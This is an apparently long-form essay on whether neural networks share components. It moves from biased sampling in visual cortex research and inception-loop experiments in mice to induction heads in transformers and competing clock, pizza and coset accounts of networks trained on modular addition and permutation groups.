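*What is the other 85% of V1 doing?* (Olshausen, 2004), a talk based on a book chapter by Olshausen and Field, lists five problems with the prevailing view. The first is biased sampling. An electrode in the cortex most easily picks up cells with large electrical spikes, and experimenters tend to keep the cells that respond to their stimuli and fire often. Olshausen estimated that they missed 5–10% of cells because the spikes were too small, another 5–10% because the cells did not respond, and 50–60% because the cells fired too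 rarely. Allowing for overlap, he estimated that researchers had adequately sampled 40% of the population, a figure he called generous.

The large figure for rarely firing cells follows from an assumption about how firing rates vary. If average rates follow an exponential distribution with mean m, the share of cells with a rate above a threshold t is:

share detected = e^(−t/m)

Suppose the true mean is one spike per second, and an experimenter overlooks cells that fire fewer than 0.8 times per second. She misses 55% of the cells. The cells she records average 1.8 spikes per second, so she also concludes that cortical cells are nearly twice as active as they are. Olshausen pointed to recordings from insects, songbirds and rodents in which cells fire very rarely, but the 50–60% figure still comes from a model rather than a count of cells.

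The second number is how well models predict the cells that researchers have sampled. In another version of the talk, Olshausen, in *What the other 85% of V1 is doing*, put the share of the variation in responses that models explain at 30–40%. Combining the two gives:

0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12

0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16

That leaves roughly 85% of V1's function unaccounted for. This estimate measures how much of V1 researchers have not examined, not the share of cells that are unlike Gabor filters. Some of the unsampled cells may turn out to be ordinary simple cells that seldom fire.

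People who study artificial networks avoid part of this problem because they can record every neuron on every image, without noise. They can measure a neuron that rarely fires as easily as one that fires often. But they can still recreate the bias when they choose which neurons to write about.

The other problems carry over more directly. Experimenters had mostly used spots, bars and gratings, and they could not test every possible image. Olshausen noted that an 8 × 8 pixel patch with 64 levels of grey allows 2³⁸⁴ images, more than 10¹⁰⁰. He also thought that the pressure to tell a story led researchers to show where a theory fits the data and not where it fails. He asked whether the distinction between simple and complex cells is real or a result of stimulating cells with bars of light.

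Another problem was context, because a filter measured with an isolated line would not predict the effect of what surrounds the line. In an experiment he cited, Knierim and Van Essen found that surrounding a line with a textured background reduced the responses of 122 cells by 34% on average.

The joint review by Carandini and colleagues shows where the more optimistic modellers stood. Olshausen co-wrote it, contributing a section on what remains unknown, so it isn't a rebuttal of him. In the review, understanding a cell means being able to predict its response to any stimulus, including natural scenes. The authors agree that the linear receptive field is not enough for that. They think models built on it still "hold promise" if they add nonlinear mechanisms, such as ones that adjust a cell's sensitivity to the surrounding image. They leave open whether some fundamental ingredient is missing.

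They also defend having a standard model at all. For decades, they argue, it helped researchers notice responses that the linear receptive field could not predict, and such surprising findings were especially worth publishing.

Experimenters can also partly address the complaint about hand-picked stimuli by using random noise, which doesn't require guessing a shape in advance. They show a cell the noise and average the images that came just before each spike. If the cell behaves like one linear filter, the average recovers that filter. Carandini and colleagues give an example from a guinea pig's retina, where a filter estimated with noise, followed by a simple nonlinear step, explained 81% of the variance in the cell's response to new noise. They warn that the model would quickly perform worse if the contrast changed.

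The averaging also fails for complex cells. They respond equally to a pattern and to its negative, so the two cancel and the average shows almost nothing. Researchers have other methods for such cells, but each one assumes something about the form of the answer.

### Letting a model choose the image

Walker, Sinz and colleagues (2019), in *Inception loops discover what excites neurons most using deep predictive models*, tried to find what excites neurons without guessing its shape first. They showed each of five mice 5,000 different photographs, and another 100 repeated ten times, while recording from over 2,000 V1 cells per mouse. Overnight they trained a convolutional network to predict each cell's response to a photograph. On average it achieved 77.8% of the accuracy that the noise in the recordings allowed.

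Walker and colleagues then used the network in place of the mouse. They ran feature visualisation on it, much as Olah and colleagues did on InceptionV1, to generate the image with the highest predicted response for each cell, which they call the cell's most exciting input. On the following days they showed these images to the same mice and measured whether the real cells responded as the network predicted.

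Many of the images looked unlike Gabor patterns, with sharp corners, checkerboards, curved strokes and irregular dotted textures. Across the five mice, 569 of 750 cells responded more strongly to their most exciting input than to the best linear filter. The difference was statistically significant for 228 of these cells, while only ten cells showed a significant difference in favor of the linear filter.

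In one mouse, the researchers also searched a fine grid of Gabor parameters for the pattern that the model predicted each cell would respond to most strongly. Of 150 cells, 131 responded more strongly to the most exciting input than to this Gabor pattern, 93 of them significantly. Two responded significantly more strongly to the Gabor pattern. This is a strong test of the standard model because, under the formula above, even a complex cell should respond best to a Gabor pattern.

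The team searched 5,000 new photographs for the patch predicted to excite each cell most. These patches often looked very much like the generated images, so those images were not just quirks of the optimisation. The generated images still did better for 114 of the 150 cells.

Walker and colleagues kept mouse V1 cells that responded reliably and that both the linear and the nonlinear model predicted fairly well, then picked the 150 per mouse for which the nonlinear model had the largest advantage. Picking by that advantage favours cells that depart from the standard model, but the earlier step excludes cells that the linear model predicts badly, which may depart from it even further. The 131 out of 150 therefore does not give the share of mouse V1 cells that are unlike a Gabor filter. A cell can also respond more to a generated image that is only a slightly improved Gabor pattern, so some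 of the 131 may still prefer shapes close to a Gabor filter.

Later work has used the method to test other assumptions. Ding and colleagues (2022) argue that the usual drawn stimuli "make strong assumptions" about which features a cell prefers and which changes it ignores. They generated sets of varied images that all excite the same cell, and found that many mouse cells, unlike the classic simple and complex cells, tolerate a shift in the stripes within only part of their field of view. *MEIcoder* (2025) uses the generated images to reconstruct what an animal saw from its brain activity. The idea is to add up every cell's most exciting input, weighted by how strongly that cell responded.

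Mice have poor eyesight and a different visual system from cats and monkeys, so the findings might not carry over. But there is some similar evidence from macaque monkeys. *Complexity and Diversity in Sparse Code Priors Improve Receptive Field Characterization* compares models that predict the responses of macaque V1 cells. Models did much better when their first stage used complex shapes learned by sparse coding than when it used Gabor filters, especially for cells already found to prefer complex patterns. Sparse coding first became known for producing Gabor-like patterns, but it can also produce other patterns that help explain V1.

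Better stimuli do not correct the bias in researchers' choice of cells to record. A survey by the Allen Brain Observatory reduced this bias by recording about 60,000 cells in mice, including ones with weak or unusual responses. According to Technology Networks' *Nine out of ten visual neurons don't work the way we thought*, fewer than 10% of them responded as the textbook model predicts. About two-thirds of the rest responded reliably to something in the experiment, but in more specialised ways than the classic models predict. The remaining third showed some activity but did not respond reliably to any of the stimuli, and their function is still unclear.

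## Does the standard test for induction heads show that models share a mechanism?

The best-known candidate for a universal component in language models is the induction head, an attention head that helps a model continue a pattern from earlier in the same text. Researchers have found induction heads in transformers ranging from two-layer toy models to one with 13 billion parameters, and they usually identify them by their behavior on repeated strings of random tokens. If heads in two models pass that test, the models do the same thing with repeated text, but they may do it with different circuits. The test also doesn't measure how much either model relies on the head for anything else.

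### How an induction head works

To bring in information from earlier tokens, an attention head turns each token's list of numbers into three shorter lists, called the query, the key and the value. For the token at position i, the head compares that token's query with the key of every token up to and including i, and converts the matches into attention weights that add up to 1. It then adds up the values in those proportions:

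output(i) = Σⱼ A(i, j) · v(j)

A(i, j) is the weight that position i gives to position j, and v(j) is the value at position j. Queries and keys determine where the information comes from, and values determine what the information is.

An induction head follows the rule "if B came after A earlier in the text, and A has just appeared again, predict B". Suppose the text so far is "blue kettle sang blue", with one token per word. Predicting "kettle" takes two heads in different layers:

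1. In an earlier layer, a previous-token head attends from each token to the one before it. At "kettle", it adds the information that the preceding token was "blue".
2. In a later layer, the induction head's query at the final "blue" matches any key that contains "preceded by blue". The only match is at "kettle".
3. The induction head copies "kettle" from there, which raises the probability of "kettle" as the next token.

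A single layer of ordinary attention can't do this, because the weight between the final "blue" and "kettle" would depend only on those two tokens, and the word "kettle" contains no information about having followed "blue". The rule also works for any A and B, including pairs that never appeared together in training, so it isn't a memorised table of common word pairs.

### How a discovery became a template

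Researchers at the AI company Anthropic found induction heads in 2021 and named them afterwards. They took small transformers that had attention heads but no feed-forward blocks, split the calculation into separate paths from input to output, and worked out from the weights what each path did. The two-layer models contained induction heads, and the one-layer models did not.

That is about as open-ended as inspection by hand can be, but the choice of models still limited what it could find. The researchers picked attention-only models because they could break them down mathematically, and these models could not contain any mechanism that needs neurons or more than two layers.

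In a targeted follow-up search, *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) investigated whether the same heads account for most in-context learning in large models. They used "in-context learning" to mean that models predict later tokens in a text better than earlier ones. They conceded that the earlier work had defined induction heads vaguely, giving the name to heads with a cluster of behaviours and mechanisms that tended to occur together. Because the weights of large models were much harder to read, they defined an induction head by its behaviour alone.

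### The two scores

Their definition has two parts, which they measure with separate scores. Both scores use random tokens, excluding the most and least common ones, and average over ten examples.

For the *prefix-matching score*, they generate 25 random tokens, repeat the sequence four times, and measure how much attention the head gives to the tokens that induction would pick. Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, use a version with two copies, which is easier to write down:

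score = (1 / (L − 1)) · Σᵢ A(tᵢ, mᵢ₊₁)

L is the length of the random sequence, tᵢ is the position of its i-th token in the second copy, and mᵢ₊₁ is the position of the following token in the first copy. A head that always attends only to the right token scores 1.

For the *copying score*, Olsson and colleagues convert the head's output into its direct effect on the score of every possible next token. They subtract the average effect, discard the negative values, and calculate the share of the remaining increase that goes to the token the head attended to. They rescale this share to run from −1 to 1.

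Random tokens serve the same purpose as the drawn arcs used to test curve detectors. In ordinary text, a simpler head might attend to a word because it would plausibly come next, whether or not it had followed the current word before. Random sequences rule that out, but they test only for literal repeats. A head that matched only meaningful patterns, such as a word and its translation, would score close to zero.

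Small details of the stimuli can also change the scores. Olsson and colleagues put a start-of-sequence marker before the repeated tokens, and report that without it some heads that matched prefixes on real data got abnormally low scores. They forgot the marker in the copying test.

They give no cut-off for either score. They describe the measurements as a continuum in which a clear subset of heads scores far above chance, and say the separation is less sharp in their large models than in their small ones.

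### What the test found

Olsson and colleagues examined 34 transformers, saving copies of each during training. These included small models with one to six layers, with and without feed-forward blocks, and six larger ones with 13 million to 13 billion parameters. Induction heads formed in every series, and the only ordinary models without them had a single layer. The heads formed abruptly, early in training, as in-context learning jumped from under 0.15 to about 0.4 nats (a unit of prediction error), where it stayed.

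This is much broader evidence than Olah and colleagues had for curve detectors in 2020, and it includes counts and scores. But the 34 models are not independent tests, because one company trained all of them, once each, and models trained on the same dataset saw the same examples in the same order. Two outside checks help a little. Tom Lieberum applied the test to the public models GPT-2 and GPT-Neo and found likely induction heads, mostly from the middle layers onwards. Redwood Research found them reliably in two-layer attention-only models.

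Heads that pass the test can behave quite differently on other text. Olsson and colleagues describe three from their largest model:

| Head | Behaviour on other text | Copying score | Prefix-matching score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literal copying | Repeats names and phrases from earlier in a passage | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| Translation | Attends to the word in an earlier language that comes next in meaning | 0.20 | 0.85 |
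| Pattern matching | Attends to earlier lines of the same category, such as a colour followed by an animal | 0.69 | 0.94 |

All three count as induction heads. Olsson and colleagues take this as a sign that induction heads are more general than their definition, and that literal copying may be a special case of a looser rule, which is to find something similar earlier in the text and continue by analogy. They may be right. But a researcher could not tell from the scores alone which of the three she had found, and a claim that two models share "an induction head" could refer to a head that copies in one and a head that translates in the other.

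Testing every head for both properties also showed that, in models with more than 16 layers, a few heads scored well on prefix matching but had negative copying scores. These heads attend to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token, then make that token less likely to be predicted. Olsson and colleagues list them as an open question. Later researchers who check only the attention pattern would count such a head as an induction head, even though an induction head makes the attended token more likely.

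### Different circuits with the same score

In the small attention-only models, the test does pick out a shared mechanism. The behavioural measures correlate well with measures calculated directly from the weights, and every induction head in the original study used a previous-token head in the way described above.

GPT-2 has another way to get the same result. Olsson and colleagues report evidence of a mechanism they call "pointer-arithmetic", which would work like this on "blue kettle sang blue". At the final "blue", an earlier head attends to the first "blue" and copies its position, 1. The induction head adds one to that position and attends to position 2, which holds "kettle". No previous-token head is involved. The induction head gets the information about what followed "blue" through its query instead of its key.

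On repeated random tokens, both circuits would produce the same attention pattern and make the same token more likely. Olsson and colleagues explain that the models in their study can't use the pointer mechanism because they never add position information to the token's vector. So the circuit a model uses depends on a design choice unrelated to induction.

They also built a model that needs only one layer. They changed the design so that each key could blend the current token's key with the previous one:

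new kⱼ = σ(α) · kⱼ + (1 − σ(α)) · kⱼ₋₁

Here kⱼ is the key at position j, α is a number that the model learns for each head, and σ maps it to between 0 and 1. The blend gives each token information about the token before it, so no earlier head has to supply it. One-layer models with this change went through the same jump in in-context learning, but ordinary one-layer models did not. This supports the idea that induction drives the jump and confirms that the behaviour doesn't require the two-head circuit.

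Olah and colleagues had wanted better evidence of universality to show the same features in many networks and the same pattern of weights connecting them. Olsson and colleagues say their analysis extends universality to circuits, and it does for the small attention-only models. For models with feed-forward blocks, which include almost every language model in use, they write that they can't yet reverse-engineer induction heads, and they infer that the mechanism is the same from similar measurements. GPT-2 is a reason to be careful with that inference.

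Redwood's replication indicates how much the simple description leaves out, even in two-layer models. The group replaced each head's attention with an idealised version and measured how much of the head's effect on prediction error remained. An exact previous-token pattern recovered 99% of the previous-token head's effect. For the induction head, a simple version of the rule recovered about 65%, and adding matches on the last two tokens recovered another 10%, leaving about a quarter unexplained.

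### Does a high score mean that the model relies on the head?

The universality of induction heads would be of limited interest if the heads were unimportant. Researchers usually test importance by ablation, which means removing a head and measuring what gets worse. In small attention-only models, Olsson and colleagues found that almost all in-context learning came from induction heads. They had no ablations for the large models, and they call the evidence there correlational. The alternative explanation they found most compelling is that models learn early in training to combine heads across layers in general. Induction heads would then appear alongside other two-head mechanisms, which could account for much of the in-context learning in larger models.

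One of their measures could detect such mechanisms, because it doesn't depend on what a head does. They recorded each model's error on 10,000 tokens before and after the jump, and again with each head removed:

s(h) = d · (error without head h − error with all heads)

The vector d is the change in error over the jump, scaled to length 1, and the dot means multiplying the two vectors token by token and adding up the results. A negative s means that removing the head is like undoing the jump. Induction heads had negative values, but a head in the six-layer attention-only model that was not an induction head did too. It formed late in training, and Olsson and colleagues don't know what it is. They would have missed it if they had scored heads only for induction.

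Sabry and Belz tested whether strengthening the induction signature makes a model rely on it more. They trained transformers with about 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion parameters, either on ordinary text alone or on text with short copying exercises mixed in. Each exercise consisted of 20 random tokens followed by the same 20 tokens in the same order, in reverse, or in one of these two orders chosen by coin flip. At the start of training, an exercise preceded about half of the text samples, and this proportion fell steadily to zero. Models of the same size received the same amount of training computation.

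They then removed the heads with the highest induction scores and measured the effect on 19 small tasks in which the model has to work out a rule from ten examples, such as capitalising a word. As a control, they removed the same number of heads at random. The figures are percentage changes in the average score:

| Model size | Ordinary text: induction heads removed | Ordinary text: random heads removed | Same-order copying: induction heads removed | Same-order copying: random heads removed |
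|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.13 billion | −22.6 | +17.0 | −4.9 | +7.3 |
| 0.5 billion | −14.6 | −4.2 | −10.3 | +3.8 |
| 1 billion | −19.5 | −4.0 | −14.5 | −2.6 |

At every model size and with every kind of training, removing induction heads hurt performance more than removing random ones. This is good evidence that high-scoring heads matter for these tasks. Sabry and Belz also cite work by Crosbie and Shutova, who found that removing a small share of induction heads from larger models cut the benefit of examples on abstract pattern tasks by up to about 32%.

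Sabry and Belz's main conclusion is that a mechanism can become more visible without becoming more necessary, because removing induction heads always lowered the score most in the models trained on ordinary text. Their numbers support this less firmly than their summary suggests. In the smallest model, removing random heads *improved* the score by 17%, so the measurement is noisy there. At 0.5 billion parameters, the ranking reverses once the random control is subtracted. Removing induction heads lowered the score by 10.4 points more than removing random heads in the ordinary model, and by 14.1 points more in the model trained on same-order copying. At 1 billion, the ordinary model had both the clearer early induction peaks and the larger drop, so the model with the more visible mechanism also relied on it more.

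The same study gives a stronger reason not to treat the score as a yes-or-no test. The highest induction scores were close to 1 in the two smaller models but well below 0.5 in the largest. A researcher who required a score of 0.5 would conclude that the largest model had no induction heads, yet removing its best candidates reduced its performance by 19.5%, nearly as much as in the smallest. Sabry and Belz suggest that the behaviour may be spread across more heads in a wider model. Their method could also lower the scores, because they averaged each layer's top score over three training runs, and the strongest head may be in a different layer each time.

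The ablation also removed more than induction heads. The method removes the top 2% of heads in each layer, with a minimum of one, which is always exactly one head because the layers have 12 to 24 heads. In the 0.5-billion-parameter model trained on ordinary text, this removed 30 heads, of which only seven had a positive induction score. The score measures only attention, not copying, so the removed heads could have included some that suppress the repeated token.

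Other kinds of head may be responsible for part of the damage. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compared induction heads with function vector heads, whose output compactly summarizes the task that a set of examples illustrates. The two groups have few heads in common, and function vector heads appear slightly deeper in the model. After removing heads of each kind, Yin and Steinhardt concluded that function vector heads drive in-context learning.

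They also found that function vector heads have relatively high induction scores, and that induction heads have relatively high function vector scores. Anyone who ranks heads by induction score and removes the top few may therefore remove some function vector heads too, and attribute their effect to induction. Sabry and Belz took their 19 tasks from the research that introduced function vectors, so their results may be especially prone to this error.

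Part of the disagreement is about what in-context learning means. Olsson and colleagues measured how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th, and noted that most researchers use the term for learning a task from a few examples. Induction heads could explain most of the improvement on long texts but much less of the ability to learn a new task. The induction score can't show whether they do, because it measures how a head responds to repetition, not what the rest of the model does with the head's output.

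Sabry and Belz also looked for heads that copy backwards, the reverse of induction. Even models trained on reversed sequences scored close to zero. They take this as evidence of a strong asymmetry between forward and backward copying, and cite other research that found the same. But their backward score measures attention to the earlier copy of the same token. A head could continue a reversed sequence by attending directly to the token before that copy, and it would score zero. The asymmetry may well be real, but this test could miss one of the simplest ways of copying backwards.

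### When and where previous-token heads form

The induction circuit in the small models depends on previous-token heads, which are simpler and easier to track. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, used them to ask what it would mean for two models to have "the same" component. He writes that components could correspond by doing the same job, forming at the same point in training, sitting at a similar depth, connecting to other components in the same way, or occupying a similar region of the space of possible weights.

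He tested two of these, timing and position, on Pythia, a family of public language models. He took four sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, and nine models of each size that started from different random weights, making 36 in all. Each read ten English stories of about 1,000 words at 16 points in its training. For every head, Trott calculated the average attention from each token to the one before it:

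R = (1 / (n − 1)) · Σ A(i, i − 1), for i from 2 to n

where n is the number of tokens in the sentence. He then followed the highest R in each model over time.

Previous-token attention began to rise at around 1,000 training steps, or about 2 billion tokens, in all four model sizes. A single curve for all 36 models, with training step as its only input, accounted for 95% of the variation. In larger models, attention began to rise slightly earlier, rose more steeply and peaked higher.

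Position was less consistent. In the 14-million-parameter models, the heads formed in layer 3 or layer 4 depending on the random start. Across model sizes, they tended only loosely towards the middle layers. When Trott measured previous-token attention in a different way, the timing results held but the position results did not.

The agreement on timing is real but fairly coarse. Most of the 16 checkpoints fall within the first 1,000 of 143,000 steps, so they are sparse after the rise begins. Any two curves that start low and climb once at about the same time will also correlate strongly, even if the heads that produce them differ. Trott acknowledges that he measured only where the heads attend, not what they contribute to the model's predictions. He also deliberately chose the narrowest possible comparison, between models of similar design trained on the same data, reasoning that if findings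 don't carry over there, they won't carry over anywhere.

### Are induction heads a fair sample?

Trott argues that induction heads are especially promising candidates for generality. Their function concerns sequences of tokens, the units a language model works with, and researchers did not define it beforehand in terms of abstract human concepts. Repeating the token that followed last time is also an obvious way to predict the next one, which is what the model is trained to do. If he is right, induction heads would partly escape the streetlight effect, because the model's task, not the researcher's vocabulary, would determine what to look for.

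The history supports him on the first point. Researchers found induction heads by analysing weights, without looking for a human category such as "noun" or "Python code". But the description still had to make sense to a person. Olsson and colleagues named the heads by analogy with inductive reasoning, and the rule fits in one short sentence. These heads became a template, while the unexplained head in the six-layer model, found through the same kind of open analysis, has no name, no test and no follow-up in other models.

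Trott's supporting evidence is also weaker than his list suggests. He says that induction heads by definition share the same connections to other heads. That is true of the original circuit, but Olsson and colleagues define the heads by behaviour, and GPT-2's pointer mechanism connects them differently. He also says that they sit at similar relative depths across models. In the data he cites, they form in the last layer of small attention-only models, in the second-to-last layer of five- and six-layer models with feed-forward blocks, and mostly in the first half of the largest models. Of the kinds of correspondence he lists, function and timing have the strongest evidence.

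His point about the training objective is convincing, but it makes induction heads less useful as evidence for universality in general. A model trained to predict text that repeats itself is likely to learn induction whether or not anything else recurs across models. Gabor filters had the same problem. Lieberum made a similar observation after finding that induction is easy to learn on artificial data even with a context of only four tokens. He thought this was generally due to how useful induction is on the data, not to the model.

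Trott chose previous-token heads for similar reasons. They are simple, probably very useful, and therefore likely to form in many models. That is a sensible way to pick a first test case, but components chosen because they seemed likely to recur can't show how often components in general recur.

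## Can expecting a particular algorithm mislead researchers about a circuit?

Nobody knows what share of a language model's components recur in other models, because nobody has a complete list of the components it could contain. For small networks trained on arithmetic, mathematicians can list every basic pattern the network could use, so researchers can check them all instead of a few favourites. But a complete list may not remove the streetlight effect. Researchers who had one have still disagreed about what these networks compute, and some first settled on an algorithm they had reason to expect.

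### Adding on a clock face

Modular addition is addition that wraps around. On a clock, 8 + 6 is 2, because the count starts again after 12. Researchers train small networks to do this with a larger number in place of 12, often a prime such as 59 or 113. The network receives two numbers, a and b, and scores every possible answer c. With 59, there are only 3,481 possible input pairs, so researchers can test every one.

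Neel Nanda and colleagues took up this task in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023) to study grokking, in which a network memorises its training examples and only much later learns the general rule. They did not start with an algorithm in mind. One of them, Tom Lieberum, noticed periodic patterns inside the network, which surprised the team. From the weights they worked out a procedure that later researchers named the clock:

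1. The network turns each number into an angle. At frequency k, the number a gets the angle 2πka/n, where n is the modulus, and the network stores the cosine and sine of that angle.
2. It adds the two angles, using the rule cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y and its counterpart for sines.
3. It scores each answer by how close its angle is to the total:

score(c) = cos(2πk(a + b − c)/n)

The right answer scores 1, but with n = 59 and k = 1 its neighbours score almost as much, 0.994. The network therefore adds up the scores from several frequencies, which all peak together only at the right answer. The frequencies are the features in this account, and the list of 29 is complete because any pattern over the 59 numbers is a sum of waves at those frequencies plus a constant.

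### Shuffling five items

Addition modulo n is an example of a group, which is a set of elements with a rule for combining any two, where every element can be undone by another. The 120 ways of shuffling five items form another group, called S₅, in which combining two shuffles means doing one after the other. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) trained networks to take two elements of a group and name the result of combining them, to find out whether networks trained on many such related tasks learn the same features.

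They generalised the clock. Mathematicians can replace each element of a group with a matrix so that multiplying the matrices mirrors combining the elements. The versions that cannot be split into smaller ones are called irreducible representations. For modular addition they are rotation matrices, roughly one set per frequency. S₅ has seven, with matrices of 1, 1, 4, 4, 5, 5 and 6 rows, and the squares of these sizes add up to the number of shuffles:

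1² + 1² + 4² + 4² + 5² + 5² + 6² = 120

This means the list has no gaps. The algorithm that Chughtai and colleagues proposed turns a and b into matrices, multiplies them, and scores each answer:

score(c) = tr(ρ(a) ρ(b) ρ(c)⁻¹)

Here ρ(a) is the matrix for a, and tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. This sum is largest when c is the right answer. The clock's cosine formula is a special case, apart from a factor of 2.

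The researchers had four kinds of evidence, mostly modelled on the evidence for the clock. In their main S₅ network, the scores followed the formula for two of the representations, which together explained 84.8% of the variation. The input weights consisted almost entirely of the same two representations. The neurons fell into separate groups, one for each representation, and the researchers could recover the matrix ρ(ab) from the neurons' activations. Removing the ρ(ab) part for the larger representation ruined the network's performance, while removing the parts that would be noise under the algorithm did no harm.

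That is more evidence than most claims about circuits have. It seemed sufficient because each step of the algorithm had a matching part of the network, and because only two items from a list of seven were needed. The weak point was the matrix multiplication step. The researchers found the product in the neurons but did not fully explain how a layer of simple neurons computed it. Only 11.3% of the variation in the larger group of neurons came from ρ(ab), and 12.1% fitted none of the expected terms. They suggested that the leftover variation was a by-product of the multiplication.

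Using the list, they compared networks on seven groups, two architectures and several random starts. They concluded that every network used the same algorithm but that the choice of representations varied from run to run, which they called evidence for weak universality and against strong universality. Across 50 runs on S₅, the most common representations were the one-row "sign" representation, which records whether a shuffle takes an odd or even number of swaps, and the four-row "standard" one, while the six-row one never appeared. Some runs learned two representations and others more.

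### A second reading of the same networks

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, repeated this set-up for S₅ and S₆ and came to a different conclusion. They too noticed early on that the activations concentrated on particular representations. But when they plotted the neurons' values before negatives were set to zero, they saw that one neuron took only a few distinct values, which matched the cosets of a subgroup.

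A subgroup is a smaller group inside the full one, such as all the shuffles that leave the fifth item where it is. Its cosets are equal-sized blocks that together make up the full group. In this example, each block contains all the shuffles that send the fifth item to the same place.

A neuron can use such blocks to rule out answers. Suppose it detects whether two shuffles, one after the other, move item 1 to place 5. It gives the first shuffle a value of 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4, depending on where item 1 goes. It gives the second shuffle the negative of the value for the place whose item that shuffle moves to place 5. If the first shuffle moves item 1 to place 2, and the second moves whatever is in place 2 to place 5, the values are 2 and −2, which add up to 0. Any other total means that item 1 did not end up in place 5. Enough neurons of this kind can identify the combined shuffle without multiplying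 matrices.

The researchers then searched every possibility. S₅ has 156 subgroups and the six-item group has 1,455, so for every neuron they could calculate

C = Σ (variance within each coset) / (total variance)

and take the subgroup with the lowest value. In 228 networks, over 99.2% of neurons scored below 1, and most scored below 0.000001, which means that they were practically constant within each block.

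Most of the earlier evidence fitted the coset account equally well. The trace formula also gives a high score to two shuffles that share many cosets, so network scores that follow the formula don't show that the network computed it. Removing the important directions would also break a coset circuit. Stander and colleagues could not find the matrix multiplication, except in the trivial case where the matrices are single numbers.

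They also tested predictions that only their account made. Neurons lose information because they turn negative totals into zero. If what matters is whether a total is exactly zero, replacing that rule with the absolute value should help. This change cut the network's average error from about 2 in a million to less than one in a trillion. Flipping the sign of both inputs to each neuron changed nothing, but flipping only one reduced accuracy from nearly 100% to 0%.

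The choice of description also affects whether features appear universal. Stander and colleagues found that neurons using one kind of subgroup lined up with one representation in some runs and a different one in others. A researcher counting representations would record different features across these runs, while one counting cosets would record the same feature each time. Part of the variation between runs may therefore come from the set of features researchers use to describe them.

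### Fitting the two accounts together

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found that both teams had described real properties of individual neurons. Their explanation is easiest to picture with four items. Give each item a corner of a tetrahedron, so that a shuffle turns or reflects the tetrahedron and its corners swap places. A neuron's weight for shuffle x is then

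f(x) = a · ρ(x)b

where b is a corner, ρ(x)b is where the shuffle sends it, and a is a direction along which the neuron measures the result. The corner can land in only four places, so the weight is the same for all shuffles that send it to the same place, which is the coset pattern. The weight is also a combination of entries from the matrix ρ(x), which is the representation pattern. For S₅, the solid has five corners in four dimensions. Wu and colleagues proved that a neuron's weights have this form exactly when they have both earlier properties.

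S₅ has two four-row representations, and Chughtai and colleagues could not explain why networks in the first study learned one much more often than the other. This picture explains the difference. The smallest suitable set has 5 corners for the common representation and 10 for the rare one. A full circuit needs a neuron for every pair of corners, so the common representation requires at least 25 neurons and the rare one at least 100. The preference is predictable when researchers measure complexity by the number of neurons required.

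Wu and colleagues also set a harder test, reasoning that a correct explanation should make it possible to guarantee a network's accuracy without trying every input. Their program builds an idealised network from the explanation, calculates the margin by which the right answer wins, and bounds how far the real network's scores can be from the idealised ones. An input counts towards the guaranteed accuracy only if the margin is larger than that bound.

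Researchers trained 100 networks on S₅ and used each explanation to prove a lower bound on each network's accuracy. The coset explanation gave a bound of 0% for all of them. The new explanation gave an average bound of 50.4%, with nearly 100% for about half the networks and 0% for most of the rest. Computing the new bound took about a third of the time needed to run every input.

A guarantee of 0% does not show that the coset account is false. Wu and colleagues had to make pessimistic assumptions wherever it left details unspecified, and they concede that some may have been too strong. The failures of their own account are more informative, because many of the networks with no guarantee really did depart from it, for example by missing pairs of corners. All 100 networks had both of the neuron properties that the earlier teams had reported, so a researcher relying on those properties would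 have concluded that they all shared a mechanism. The fuller explanation fits only about half of them.

The team also repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network for which the coset account could not be right, and the results again appeared to support it. These interventions were designed to go beyond correlation and had convinced Stander and colleagues, but they were only weak evidence for the coset account.

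### The pizza

Small transformers can learn modular addition with an algorithm other than the clock. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained two kinds of small transformer to add modulo 59. One had ordinary attention, like the networks Nanda and colleagues studied, and the other had constant attention, which weights both inputs equally whatever they are. Both arranged the numbers in circles, the most recognisable sign of the clock. But the clock adds angles by multiplying cosines and sines, and only ordinary attention can do that multiplication.

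Zhong and colleagues proposed that the network with constant attention averages the two points on the circle instead. On a 12-hour clock, the midpoint between 8 and 6 lies in the direction of 7. The midpoint between 1 and 1 is 1 itself, directly opposite. Both sums equal 2, and every pair that adds to 2 has its midpoint on the line through 1 and 7. The network only has to work out which line the midpoint is on, which divides the disc into slices like a pizza. The method fails when the numbers are opposite each other, as with 4 and 10, because the midpoint is then the centre, which lies on every line. The scores reflect this weakness:

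score(c) = |cos(πk(a − b)/n)| · cos(2πk(a + b − c)/n)

The second factor is the clock formula. The first shrinks as the two numbers move towards opposite sides of the circle, and it gave the researchers something to test:

| Test | Constant attention | Ordinary attention |
|---|---|---|
| How similarly a score responds to changes in the two inputs (1 means identically) | 0.99 | 0.33 |
| Spread of the right answer's score among pairs with the same a − b, relative to the overall spread | 0.17 | 0.85 |
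| Accuracy using only the three main circles | 91.4% | 100% |

The constant-attention network matched the pizza on all three. With each circle isolated, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the network's scores, and the clock formula explained about 75%. A researcher who knew only the clock would have found circles and a 75% fit, and could easily have attributed the remaining variation to noise.

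### One algorithm or two?

Overlapping teams centred on McGill University have since argued in two papers that the dispute is mostly about description. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, the researchers analysed two networks that Zhong and colleagues had released, one labelled clock and one labelled pizza. They grouped all the neurons with the same frequency and studied the values that reached each group. A true clock would put those values on a ring, but in both networks they formed a filled disc, and two dimensions accounted for more than 99% of the variation. Neurons in the supposed clock also fired most strongly when a and b were close together, which researchers had taken as the mark of the pizza. The team concludes that the clock circuit is possible in theory but "does not occur naturally in practice".

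The disc is strong evidence about the first layer because it comes from the released networks and doesn't depend on a theory of what the neurons compute. The broader claim that the two are the same algorithm is less secure. Zhong and colleagues measured the final scores, and the two networks did differ there. The statistical comparison across hundreds of new networks also assumes that each neuron adds one wave in a to one wave in b. Earlier fits support this assumption, but it excludes the clock's form from the start.

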